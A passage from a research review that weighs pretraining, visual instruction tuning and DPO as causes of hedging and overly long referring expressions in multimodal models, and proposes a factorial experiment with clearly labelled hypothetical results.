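| "possibly" | 1.46× | 481 | 593 | 1.2× |
| "indicates" | 1.43× | 67 | 251 | 3.7× |
| "likely" | 1.33× | 140 | 362 | 2.6× |
| All hedges | 1.48× | 1,874 | 4,263 | 2.3× |

This study points to a likely source for the change at each step, which a comparison of a base model with its tuned version does not. Judges score hedged answers higher, so the preferred answers contain more hedges, and a model trained to prefer them hedges more. The vision encoder and the connector stayed fixed during DPO, so the added hedging didn't come from a poorer encoding of the images.

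The share of answers with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55% on one set of questions and from 79% to 98% on another. The first increase is much larger in percentage points, but the odds of hedging rose by similar factors, about tenfold on the first set and thirteenfold on the second. The DPO formula predicts roughly this pattern if the training rewarded hedging about equally on both sets.

Some steps in this argument are weaker than others. GPT-4V, which rated the answers in VLFeedback, wasn't one of the three judges that scored the rewritten answers. The counts of hedges are totals, not rates per word, so they would also rise if DPO made the answers longer. Length is unlikely to explain all of the rise, because "possibly" appeared only 1.2 times as often after DPO, while "indicates" appeared 3.7 times as often. But the expressions that the labels favored most aren't the ones that increased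 most. The model may have learned a generally cautious manner instead of particular phrases, or something else about the training may have contributed.

### What neutral labels would add

To rule out other causes, researchers would need to train the same model on the same pairs of answers with labels that don't favor hedging. Liang and colleagues have already made such labels, because their main aim was to replace the judge.

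They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal states down into many separate features. Some of these features can respond to both images and text. An answer's grounding score is

grounding = features that respond to both the answer and the image / features that respond to the answer

If an answer activates 20 of the shared features and the image activates 15 of those, the score is 0.75. The researchers labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. With these labels, preferred answers contained 3,032 hedges and rejected ones 2,977, a ratio of 1.02.

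They don't report how much LLaVA hedged after training on these labels, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the judge. DPO on VLFeedback might make a model hedge more whatever the labels, for example because the answers come from other models, which have their own habits. If training on the neutral labels had raised the number of hedges from 1,874 to 3,000, the judge's preferences would account for 1,263 of the 2,389 extra hedges, or just over half. If the number had stayed at 1,874, they would account for all of them.

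The comparison would need to count hedges per hundred words, because the new labels were neutral about hedging but favored the shorter answer in 76% of pairs. Liang and colleagues report that the LLaVA models trained on these labels wrote shorter answers that mentioned fewer objects. Pairs in which both answers came from the model being trained would make a better test, because their lengths were much closer. Researchers could also reverse the judge's labels. If the model then hedged less than it had before DPO, the labels would clearly control the direction of the change.

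The choice of labels can change how much a multimodal model puts into a description. LLaVA-1.5 originally mentioned 51.8% of the objects in one set of pictures. This rose to 54.3% after tuning with the judge's labels and fell to 48.0% with the grounding labels, although the pretrained model, answer pairs and training method were the same. The effect isn't universal, since InternVL3, a stronger model, mentioned slightly more objects with the grounding labels than with the judge's.

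### Different judges and human raters

LLM judges don't always favour hedged answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that, with text-only answers, every judge tested, including GPT-4o, was biased against answers that expressed a degree of confidence, especially those that expressed uncertainty. A developer who used such judges might train the same pretrained model to hedge less. That change would be hard to explain if a tuned model's hedging simply reflected how often people hedge on the web.

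Even a small bias in the preference data can matter. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) studied formats such as lists, bold text and emojis, also in text-only models. Adding biased examples that made up less than 1% of the data gave a reward model a significant bias, which further training, including a form of DPO, could then exploit. The paper also reports that human raters have strong format preferences.

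In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether human raters could be responsible for words that text-only models overuse. They had a small base Llama and its tuned version continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The tuned version used "underscore" as a verb 29 times as often as the base version. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used all but one of them more often than the human authors did.

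The researchers then made 30 pairs of abstracts. Both abstracts in a pair covered the same topic and were similar in length, but one had many of these words and the other few. The researchers left out abstracts containing words like "delve", which participants might recognize as a sign of AI. The participants came from countries in the Global South, where companies often recruit raters. They preferred the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

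That is a very slight preference, but DPO can magnify it. Under DPO's usual assumption about how people choose, it corresponds to a difference in reward of

ln(52.4 / 47.6) ≈ 0.096

Liang and colleagues set β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, to 0.1. At that value, the ideal model's odds of writing the first kind of abstract instead of the second would rise by a factor of e^0.96, or about 2.6. Readers might well notice the preference's effect on the model, even though no individual rater would notice the preference itself.

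Juzek and Ward show that raters have a preference that could cause the overuse, but they trained no model, so they don't show that it did. The tuned Llama had also been instruction-tuned, which they set aside because nobody had linked instruction tuning to overused words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, concludes from this work and an earlier study that the overuse is consistent with an origin in human feedback and that training data doesn't explain it. Neither claim has been tested in a training experiment like the one on hedging, so the first is better supported than the second.

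### Changing the examples instead of the preferences

Instruction tuning can change a model's wording more directly, because the model learns to imitate the example answers. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote a question about each of 5,000 photographs and answered it twice, once following an instruction about the form of the answer and once without one. For each of two Llama backbones, the researchers tuned one multimodal model on the first set of answers and another on the second.

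The researchers then had the models classify short texts, such as movie reviews, using only the labels given in the prompt. In one example, the model tuned with format instructions answered "positive". The model tuned without them answered "The sentiment of the movie review is positive", which is correct but not in the requested format. The backbone, a Llama 2 model already tuned for chat, had answered "positive" before it learned to process images, so the full-sentence answer came from the new tuning data.

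Format instructions also helped when the researchers replaced the photographs with written captions and tuned the language models on text alone, so the effect didn't depend on images. When the researchers added their 5,000 examples to a standard set of about 150,000 image conversations, the resulting models followed instructions better, even though the new examples made up only about 3% of the total. With the newer Llama backbone, the share of the expected words that appeared in the answers barely changed, from 66.9% to 67.4%, because the model had mostly known the right label already and had learned to leave out the words around it.

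An older experiment shows how closely the length of a model's captions can follow the length of those it was tuned on. In *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024) took one pretrained version of BLIP, an image-captioning model, and tuned it separately on four sets of captions for the same photographs. People wrote one set, and the other three came from methods that use language models to make captions more detailed.

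| Captions used for tuning | Average length in the data (tokens) | Average length of the model's captions (tokens) | Model's captions that mention an absent object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, written by people | 11.3 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 15.3 | 7.2 |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 42.0 | 13.2 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 153.8 | 21.5 |

After tuning on the longest set, the same pretrained model wrote captions 14 times as long as it did after tuning on the shortest. The longer captions mentioned more of the objects in the pictures, but they also included more invented objects and reflected more gender stereotypes.

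This result is less surprising than it looks from the numbers, because the researchers trained the model to write captions and then tested it on captions. They didn't ask it to identify one dog among three, so we don't know whether training on long captions would also have lengthened its referring expressions. The experiment also tests a kind of data more than a training stage. Developers use enriched captions in image-text pretraining too, as the Qwen team did for Qwen3-VL, and the captions might have a similar effect there.

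The experiments with LLaVA and the Llama chat models started from models already trained as assistants. In *MLAN*, Tu, Ni and colleagues (2024) instead built multimodal models on base versions of Llama. They trained the connector on the same 558,000 image-text pairs as LLaVA-1.5, then tuned each model on 186,000 examples, of which 6%, 25% or 75% were text only. With the larger backbone, the average score on image benchmarks varied by only about 3 points, while the average on text benchmarks ranged from 65.5% to 71.6%. They didn't measure how the models phrased their answers, but the same design would work well for that, since any difference in wording would have to come from the instruction data or from chance.

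### Training models to be brief

Other researchers have used post-training to make models refer to things more briefly. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) took examples from TV scripts, in which characters often introduce something with a long phrase and later use a shorter one. They made pairs in which the preferred continuation used the short phrase and the rejected one repeated the long phrase. With other pairs, they taught the model not to use the short phrase before the listener could understand it.

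They tested text-only models in a reference game in which the speaker had to describe an everyday object, such as a dustpan, without using any part of its name. The trained models shortened their messages by up to 26% over a game, and the listener became more accurate. The training data contained no such games, so the models had learned something more general than how to play them.

The multimodal models in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* learned from simulated games instead of human conversation. A speaker model wrote four descriptions of each target, and a listener model guessed which picture each one meant. The shortest description that led to a correct guess became the preferred answer, and the others became rejected answers. In later games with human listeners, the trained model's messages about photographs became 41% shorter over a game while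 its success rose by 16%. Both parts of the reward mattered, and when the researchers rewarded only brevity, a simulated listener did little better than chance.

Wright and Suhr rewarded Molmo for individual words. In the version that produced the shortest expressions with simulated gaze, each word's reward was

reward = (distance from target before the word − distance after it) / distance at the start

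If the listener's gaze starts 200 pixels from the target and "man" brings it to 100, that word earns 0.5. If "in pink" brings the gaze to the target, those words earn the other 0.5 between them, and any further detail earns nothing. These are some of the results with human listeners:

| Training | Average words | Listener found the object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Molmo) | 15.4 | 75.2 |
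| Simulated gaze, reward for each step towards the target | 4.0 | 75.5 |
| Simulated gaze, reward if it ever reaches the target | 9.5 | 80.0 |
| Listener that points after each word, reward for each step | 4.4 | 73.9 |
| Listener that points once, reward for success only | 18.1 | 86.0 |
| People (no training) | 3.4 | 92.5 |

The version that cut its expressions to 4.0 words was about as successful as the original, and the one that reached 80.0% used 9.5 words. Gaze doesn't seem essential for brevity, because a listener that pointed after each word led to expressions almost as short. Rewarding each word for its own contribution mattered more. The training changed which features the model mentioned as well as how many. The version that averaged 4.0 words came to rely mostly on position, as people do, and described one bowl simply as "Bottom-left".

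### Removing a habit and finding its cause

These experiments show that developers can train long descriptions away without repeating pretraining. Whatever caused Molmo's wordiness, Wright and Suhr reduced it with only 1,000 updates to a small set of added weights.

But the results don't show that post-training made Molmo wordy in the first place. Two models might write equally long descriptions, one because it learned from exhaustive captions and the other because raters liked thorough replies. A reward for each useful word would push both towards short descriptions, since it depends only on what the model writes and how the listener responds. We would expect the same result in either case, so it doesn't help us decide between the two explanations.

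To find the cause of a habit, researchers have to change its suspected source before the habit appears. They could retrain Molmo with shorter captions or different example answers, keep everything else the same, and see whether its descriptions still reach 15 words. Hirota and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with captions, and Liang and colleagues came close to running one with preferences.

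A successful experiment of this kind shows what a source can do, which may differ from what it did in a particular finished model. Judge models can make LLaVA-1.5 hedge more than twice as often through preference training, but the released model had no such training, so they can't be the direct reason it hedged in 79% of its answers on one set of pictures. OpenAI keeps GPT-5's preference data secret, so nobody outside the company can check whether the judges or raters favoured long descriptions.

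*Success and Cost* includes a comparison that helps test whether post-training suppresses the human habit of shortening messages over a game. In tangram games, the researchers compared their trained speaker with a Gemma 3 base model that had no instruction tuning. They had adapted only its vision encoder to the figures. The base model didn't settle on shared names either, so post-training can't have suppressed the habit in its case. However, the games used to adapt the encoder contained unrelated descriptions of the same figure, which may have discouraged the model from reusing its words.

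### Was the habit already there?

Someone who credits pretraining could reply that tuning only increased a tendency the model already had. LLaVA-1.5 hedged often before DPO, and its earlier word choices still affected how it hedged afterwards. "Appears to be" and "possibly" were its two most common hedges before and after, even though "possibly" increased the least of the hedges that Liang and colleagues list separately.

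LLaVA-1.5 had already been through visual instruction tuning before the study began. Its tuning data included the image conversations that Liang and colleagues used to train their autoencoder, and GPT-4 had written the answers in those conversations. Several of the features that responded only to text reacted to hedging phrases like "what appears to be a backyard setting". The hedging that DPO multiplied could therefore have come from instruction tuning, from GPT-4's own post-training or from web text.

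The judge's labels can explain why hedged statements became more common during DPO and plain ones less common. Even if the model had learned to hedge from web text, that wouldn't explain the shift.

The reply has better evidence when it comes to length, since a multimodal model can write far too much before anyone has tuned it to be an assistant. *Success and Cost* put a sample game with short human captions in the prompt to show its base models what kind of description was wanted. Without the captions, the models wrote very long descriptions that sometimes had nothing to do with the picture. Pixtral, another model in the study, went on too long even with the captions, until the researchers ended each sample description with a written stop signal.

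This failure differs from the one Ma and colleagues found, though. A base model that doesn't stop at the right point may drift away from the picture altogether, while a tuned model writes three relevant sentences about a dog and then stops. The base models also wrote descriptions of a suitable length once the prompt showed them how. After pretraining, they could already write both long and short descriptions, and the experiments with captions and preferences show that tuning can determine which kind a user gets by default.

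## Looking inside the model and tracing its training data

Most of the evidence so far comes from what models write or the probabilities they assign to words. Researchers can also compare the internal workings of a base model and its tuned version, or search the training data for the source of a reply. The first approach requires open weights, and the second usually requires open training data as well. Nearly all of the results come from text alone. The exceptions are a small experiment on fine-tuned multimodal models and a study that traces such models' answers to training examples.

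### How models make verbs agree

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied subject-verb agreement, the rule that requires "he speaks" but "I speak". They looked for the circuit behind it, the parts of the network that handle agreement, and concentrated on attention heads, which carry information from one word to another.

To find the heads that matter, they gave a model two prompts that differed only in the subject, such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he" and the same text ending in "I". While the model processed the "I" prompt, they replaced one head's output with what that head had produced for "he". They then measured how far this moved the model towards "speaks":

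recovery = (preference after the swap − preference with "I") / (preference with "he" − preference with "I")

The preference is how much higher the model scores "speaks" than "speak". Suppose it is 4 with "he", −4 with "I" and −2 after the swap. The recovery is then 2/8, so this one head restores a quarter of the difference.

Doing this for every head produces a map of the heads that matter for agreement in one language. Gidi and colleagues measured how strongly the maps for different languages correlated within the same model. In six base models, the average correlation between languages with this kind of agreement was 0.59. The English map was more similar to the maps for those languages when the verb needed the "-s" ending than when it didn't.

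They then repeated the analysis with fewer languages on five pairs of base and tuned models from the BLOOM, Gemma 2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2 families. Tuning changed the similarity between languages only modestly, and not in a consistent direction. By contrast, the similarity tended to grow during pretraining in a series of BLOOM checkpoints. The researchers conclude that the shared structure already exists in base models and that instruction tuning doesn't substantially reorganize it.

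However, they never compared a head in a base model with the same head in its tuned version. If tuning had moved agreement to new heads in every language at once, the similarity between languages would have stayed the same. They could test this fairly easily by correlating the base and tuned models' maps for Spanish. They also used only prompts that the model answered correctly, in a fixed format that resembles a grammar exercise more than ordinary writing.

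Still, the result is what we would expect if later training leaves such structure mostly unchanged. It also fits the finding that text models and the multimodal models built on them organize concepts almost identically.

### When banning commas shortens an answer

The form of a reply seems to be a different matter. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) added trivial restrictions to 40 ordinary requests, such as a ban on commas, bullet points or the word "the". All seven tuned models it tested gave much less thorough answers. When asked how vaccines work, Qwen 2.5 wrote 402 words in numbered steps, but only a single paragraph of 55 words when "the" was banned.

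The researchers had GPT-4o compare the answers with and without each ban. They also asked tuned models to write a normal answer first and then rewrite it to obey the ban:

| Model | Change in thoroughness, base (%) | Change in thoroughness, tuned (%) | Length kept, tuned, one step (%) | Length kept, tuned, after rewriting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8 | −26 | 49 | 96 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +7 | −48 | 13 | 59 |
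| Mistral 7B | −11 | −17 | 52 | 91 |

The thoroughness figures are averages across eight bans, and the length figures cover only the bans on commas and "the". Ten people who compared the tuned models' answers without knowing about the bans found similar losses.

Rewriting recovered much of the length, so the models were mostly able to write long answers under these restrictions but didn't do so by default. But the rewrite instruction also told them to stay comprehensive, which the original request hadn't, and that may account for some of the recovery.

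Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the length of an answer from the model's internal state just before it began to write. They scored the predictions with

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe / squared error of always guessing the average length)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0. The best scores for five tuned models ranged from 0.51 to 0.94, while two base models scored −0.59 and −4.04. The researchers conclude that tuning creates both the collapse and the internal state that predicts it.

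The probe results are weaker evidence than they appear. Two thirds of the tuned models' prompts contained a ban, and the bans made their answers much shorter, so a probe could predict length fairly well just by detecting a ban. In Qwen, R² was already 0.77 at the shallowest layer tested. Predicting length among requests without bans would be a better test. The base models' probes also had only 30 examples, compared with 120 for the tuned models. With so few examples, a probe can easily fit accidental patterns and then fail on new prompts, even if the model contains the information.

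The base models' answers may also have held up because the models ignored the bans. The researchers report how often two of the tuned models obeyed, but not how often the base models did. The base models' normal answers were also less thorough, which left less room for them to get worse.

Even so, the collapse in tuned models is large, and it could help explain what happens to image descriptions. When the researchers told Qwen not to open with a phrase like "Certainly!", its answers shrank from 448 words to 113, though they had asked for no other change. Perhaps tuned models have a few stock kinds of answer and switch between them. If so, a multimodal model told to be brief may switch to another kind of description instead of cutting the useless words from its usual one. That would fit Ma and colleagues' finding that LLaVA lost useful words too, but nobody has tested this explanation with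 images.

### Is grammar inherited and response form taught?

Together, the two studies suggest that a model learns grammar in pretraining and the form of its answers in post-training. This is plausible, but the studies used different methods, and neither applied its method to the other's subject.

Agreement is easy to explain as inherited from pretraining, because almost all well-edited text follows the rule. The example answers in instruction tuning also follow it, so tuning should not change it. Other parts of grammar do change. The tuned Llamas, for example, use present participial clauses heavily. Tuning may therefore leave a model's ability to produce correct English intact but change how often it uses each correct form, including short and long referring expressions.

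### Reading the traces of fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, developed a way to find out what a model was fine-tuned on without seeing the data. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 passages of unrelated web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's internal state at the middle layer from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the result over all the passages:

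difference = average of (state after fine-tuning − state before fine-tuning)

To interpret this difference, they had the model translate it into words, and they also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's internal states as the model wrote. For a Gemma model trained on documents with false advice about baking cakes, the difference translated into words like "culinary". When the researchers added it while the model was responding to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started to write about cake.

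The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models, most trained on a single narrow subject. An AI agent that could see these results and ask each model five questions worked out the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, the model can reduce its errors by always expecting cake. When they mixed in one passage of ordinary pretraining text for every ten fine-tuning documents, the trace became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. The mixing also made the models, especially a small Llama, worse at learning the false facts they were meant to learn.

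This is a reason to be careful with the small tuning experiments that provide much of the evidence about causes. In Hirota and colleagues' experiment, for example, BLIP learned from captions that were all long or all short, so it could reduce its errors by always predicting that length. A developer who mixed the same long captions with short answers and text-only requests might get a much smaller effect. This is only an analogy, because Minder and colleagues studied subject matter, not length, but it suggests that such experiments are better evidence that a kind of data can change a habit than of how much it does so in a commercial model.

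The researchers also compared the base and chat versions of three models and found little or no readable trace of chat tuning. They didn't have the developers' tuning data, so they looked for traces using a public dataset instead. For a multimodal test, they used three versions of Qwen2.5-VL that another team had tuned on questions about medical, food or remote-sensing images. They found almost no trace there either, although they used only text to look for it.

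Yet the behaviour of these multimodal models had changed. When the researchers wrote "Tell me about this image" without attaching one, the original model typically refused because there was no image, while the tuned versions often described the sort of image they had been trained on. Chat tuning is an even clearer example, since it can turn a model that continues text into an assistant without causing any change that this method can detect. Finding no change inside a model therefore doesn't show that its behaviour stayed the same, because the change may be in a part of the model that the method doesn't examine, or of a kind it doesn't measure.

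### Matching text against the corpus

When the training data is public, researchers can search it directly for a model's wording. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that does this for OLMo models within moments of a reply. It searches all the pretraining, mid-training and post-training data for exact matches. Starting at each word in the reply, it finds the longest passage that also appears in the data, then discards any match contained in a longer one.

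Small changes in wording can easily break an exact match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables made OLMoTrace do poorly on longer pieces of code, because each new name split the text into short fragments that many documents share. Synonyms would presumably cause the same problem in a description of a dog.

Matching grammatical patterns instead of words avoids this problem. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) studied templates, sequences of parts of speech that a model uses repeatedly, such as article, adjective, noun, preposition. Of the templates that OLMo produced, 75% appeared in its pretraining data, compared with 34% of randomly chosen non-template sequences. The paper concludes that the model learned most of its templates during pretraining, not fine-tuning.

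This shows that most of the patterns were available before tuning, but not that pretraining made the model use them so often. The same pattern can appear in both pretraining and tuning data. Templates are also common by definition, so we would expect any large corpus to contain more of them than of random sequences.

The sheer size of the pretraining data can also make it look like the source. Suppose a phrase appears once per million words in a trillion words of web text, and 100 times per million words in 100 million words of tuning data. A search would find a million matches in the web text and 10,000 in the tuning data. About 99% of the matches would be in the web text, even though the phrase is 100 times as frequent in the tuning data.

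For example, a search of web text would find plenty of matches for "appears to be", one of the hedges that Liang and colleagues studied, but the matches wouldn't explain why LLaVA used the phrase more after DPO. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, similarly notes that matches don't explain how a model combined information from several sources.

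Researchers can sometimes recover tuning data from a model's output without searching the training set. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that prompting open models with chat-format markers produces text that resembles post-training examples. This suggests that models retain some of the wording of their tuning data and that the chat format helps to bring it out. The result doesn't show how much of an ordinary reply comes from those examples.

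### Estimating which examples mattered

Influence functions are meant to measure cause more directly. They estimate how a model's prediction would change if developers retrained it without one particular example. Retraining a large model once for every example would be impossible, so researchers use an approximation:

influence ≈ g(output)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · g(example)

Each g is a gradient, which lists how the model's error on a piece of text would change with each weight. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the example also makes the output more likely. H describes how the error curves as the weights change, and its inverse corrects for some weight changes affecting the error more than others. Researchers can only approximate H in large models.

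Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions pick out relevant training examples. They made a copy of the training data and removed every sentence they could identify that contained one of four grammatical phenomena, including reflexives like "himself". They then trained small models on the original data and on the reduced copy. If only the model trained on the original data preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", it must have learned the difference from the removed sentences, and influence functions should pick out those sentences.

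On average, the method found relevant examples, but they didn't always contain the phenomenon being studied. The results also varied with the phenomenon, the size of the model and the approximation of H. The experiment used only pretraining, so it doesn't compare pretraining with tuning.

Models can even learn a construction they have never seen. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training data, and the models still learned the construction from related ones. A corpus search would find no match for such a construction, although the pattern does come from the training data.

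Influence functions also understate causes that many examples share. If a million captions all encourage long descriptions, each gets a tiny influence score, even if together they cause all of the model's verbosity. To trace a general tendency like this, researchers would need to estimate the effect of removing or replacing the whole group of captions.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, come closest to asking whether models learn a way of answering from pretraining or tuning data. They had text-only models answer a question and then state the probability that the answer was correct. From each kind of training data, they retrieved ten examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability. They measured influence more simply, by comparing gradients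 without H.

Post-training examples had more influence than pretraining examples in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, but pretraining examples had more in the 13-billion-parameter version. The larger model's stated confidence also depended more on examples that were merely about confidence than on examples about the subject of the question, while the reverse was true of the smaller model.

DPO and reinforcement learning shifted this second balance in different directions in different models, but generally didn't reverse it. Xia and colleagues take this as a hint that pretraining determines which kind of example matters more. But they compared only a few examples from each stage, chosen by shared words, so their results don't show how much pretraining or post-training contributed as a whole. They also measured influence on a stated number, not on grammar or length.

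Researchers have done very little work of this kind on multimodal models. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies influence functions to Qwen and Gemma models that describe photographs, interpret chest X-rays and answer questions about images. The method divides each training example's influence among features inside the model, which the researchers can link to particular phrases and parts of the picture. On one set of questions, removing the 256 most influential features from Gemma changed 38.3% of its answers, while removing the 256 most active features changed only 8.3%.

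They studied how images affect the ranking of training examples, not whether the influential examples come from pretraining or tuning. In the most extreme case, the rankings with and without the image had a correlation of −0.797, so the examples that mattered most with the image tended to matter least without it. Tracing a multimodal model's description of an image, such as a photograph of a black dog, should therefore include the image, since using the text alone could almost reverse the ranking.

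## A study that would separate the three contributions

To find out how pretraining, visual instruction data and helpfulness training combine to make referring expressions too long, a researcher would have to vary all three in the same kind of multimodal model. The study would add one factor to the cross-tuning design that Itzhak and colleagues used on text-only models.

### The design

The researcher starts with two base language models, A and B, that have the same architecture and size but were trained on different text. Each gets the same vision encoder and its own connector. The language model stays frozen while the connector is trained, so its writing style does not change before instruction tuning.

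Half of the models then get visual instruction tuning on short descriptions, and the other half on dense descriptions of the same images. After that, half of each group gets helpfulness training, using DPO on pairs of answers that a judge model has labelled, and the other half gets none. With three random seeds for each of the eight combinations, there are 24 runs.

The instruction data should contain no referring expressions, because the models would probably copy their length. In the test, the models then have to identify one marked object so that another person can find it, which instruction tuning won't have trained them to do.

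The outcome is the number of surplus words:

surplus = words in the model's expression − average words people use for the same object

By this measure, Molmo had a surplus of 12 words before Wright and Suhr trained it further. They also counted unnecessary words by hand in 50 examples and found an average of 13.35 for Molmo. But they counted 3.26 even for the version whose expressions averaged 4.0 words, which would leave less than one useful word per expression. A hand count evidently depends a lot on the rule for what is unnecessary, so a comparison with the length of people's expressions is safer.

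### Invented results

Suppose the 24 models produced these average surpluses, in words per expression:

| Instruction data | Helpfulness training | Backbone A | Backbone B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | none | 2 | 3 |
| Short | DPO | 4 | 5 |
| Dense | none | 7 | 8 |
| Dense | DPO | 12 | 13 |

The average effect of a factor is the difference between the four cells with one version of it and the four with the other:

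- backbone: (3 + 5 + 8 + 13)/4 − (2 + 4 + 7 + 12)/4 = 7.25 − 6.25 = 1
- instruction data: (7 + 12 + 8 + 13)/4 − (2 + 4 + 3 + 5)/4 = 10 − 3.5 = 6.5
- helpfulness training: (4 + 12 + 5 + 13)/4 − (2 + 7 + 3 + 8)/4 = 8.5 − 5 = 3.5

However, DPO adds 2 words after short data and 5 after dense data, whichever the backbone. This is an interaction, and it's easy to imagine a reason for it: a judge that likes detail can do more with a model that already writes a lot of it. One formula fits all eight cells:

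surplus = 2 + B + 5D + 2H + 3DH

B is 1 for backbone B, D is 1 for dense data and H is 1 for DPO. Otherwise they are 0.

How much of the last cell's 13-word surplus is due to helpfulness training depends on the comparison. Without DPO, that model would have had 8 surplus words, so DPO accounts for 5 of the 13, or 38%. With short data, DPO would have added only 2 words, which is 15% of 13. Averaging the two effects gives 3.5 words, or 27%.

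These answers differ because 3 of the words appear only when dense data and DPO are combined. The average effects split those words equally between the two factors. This is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could show that it is the right one. Replacing one factor at a time in the 13-word model doesn't help either, because it gives 1 word for the backbone, 8 for the data and 5 for DPO, which adds up to 14.

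The size of the interaction also depends on the unit. If DPO's effect is measured as a ratio, the interaction almost disappears and even reverses slightly, because DPO multiplies the surplus by 1.7 to 2 after short data and by 1.6 to 1.7 after dense data. The researcher should therefore choose the unit before seeing the results.

Real interactions can be large. Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO reduced variety much more in one branch of Olmo 3 than in another.

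### How much three seeds can show

Suppose the surplus varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 words. Each average effect compares 12 runs with 12 others, so with 24 independent runs its standard error is

1.5 × √(1/12 + 1/12) ≈ 0.61

The 95% margin is then about ±1.3 words, which is small enough to confirm the effects of instruction data and DPO, but not a backbone effect of 1 word. The interaction has a margin of about ±2.6 words, so an estimate of 3 words would be barely distinguishable from zero. Confirming the backbone effect would take at least five seeds per cell, or 40 runs.

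Many studies report only the uncertainty from the choice of test images. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026), for instance, resampled its images 10,000 times and always compared two methods on the same images. This is a good way to compare two particular models, but it doesn't show how much retraining them would change the result.

### Controls

The researcher should test both backbones before instruction tuning, as soon as the connector lets them process the picture. Base models need worked examples and tend to copy their length, so all the models, tuned or not, should get the same prompt format with several sets of examples. If B's expressions are already longer than A's at this point, the difference arose before instruction tuning.

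A second set of DPO runs should use the same pairs of answers with random labels. DPO compares how far training has moved the model towards answer a and towards answer b:

z = β · (log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] − log[π(b)/π_ref(b)])

If a coin flip decides which answer counts as preferred, the expected loss is

−½ log σ(z) − ½ log σ(−z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This is lowest at z = 0, where the model's odds of writing one answer instead of the other are the same as before training. Random labels should therefore not change the average length. If the expressions get longer, the judge's preference isn't the cause, and the researcher should look for another, such as the model memorizing the random labels in a small dataset.

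*Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) included this control in a study of models that fill in missing parts of images. On one of its tests, a GPT-4 rating was 66.98 before DPO, 66.94 after DPO with random labels, and 67.79 after DPO with labels from a reward model. This is the result the formula predicts, though language may not behave the same way.

It also matters where the answers in the pairs come from. When Liang and colleagues trained the smaller LLaVA-1.5 on judge-labelled answers from other models, it mentioned more of the objects in the pictures than it had before. When they used judge-labelled answers from LLaVA itself, the share of objects it mentioned fell slightly, from 51.8% to 50.8%. Using one fixed set of pairs gives every DPO run the same treatment. If each model generated its own pairs, those from the models tuned on short data would contain mostly short answers, which could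 change the interaction.

DPO can also make models say less. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) examines multimodal models that mention less of what is in a picture after preference training. So the experiment would measure the effect of one judge's labels rather than that of helpfulness training in general.

Dense descriptions contain more tokens than short ones, so the models tuned on them would get more training unless the researcher compensates. If a short answer has 16 tokens and a dense one has 144, the researcher could give each image nine short descriptions. But then the models tuned on short data would be trained on nine times as many answer endings. Adding unrelated text to the short data avoids that but changes the mix of training data. Trying both methods on one backbone would be sensible.

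Developers sometimes reduce the imbalance by weighting the tokens. Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molmo2*, a newer version of Molmo that also processes video, give most answers a weight of 4/√n, where n is the number of tokens in the answer. If that weight applies to every token, a whole answer counts for

n × 4/√n = 4√n

The dense answer then has a weight of 48 and the short one 16, a ratio of three to one instead of nine to one. Whatever weighting the researcher chooses, it has to be the same in all the runs.

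Human listeners should judge whether each expression identifies its target, because a two-word expression that fits three dogs has no surplus words but doesn't tell the listener which dog is meant. Wright and Suhr played each expression to three people and counted it as successful if at least two clicked inside the right box. All three agreed on 77.4% of the examples.

Using a model as the listener would cost less than using people, but the results could be misleading. On a score that combined length and success, one version of Molmo ranked first with Wright and Suhr's Qwen listener but only fifth out of nine with human listeners.

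Image-text pretraining needs a separate experiment because adding it as a fourth factor would double the number of runs. After the connector stage, the researcher could train all parts of the model on either exhaustive or short captions, then tune it on the short or dense instruction data. With backbone A only and no DPO, this takes 12 more runs. The experiment would show whether captions can lengthen referring expressions and whether later tuning on short descriptions removes the effect, but it would not detect any interaction with DPO.

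### What each side should expect

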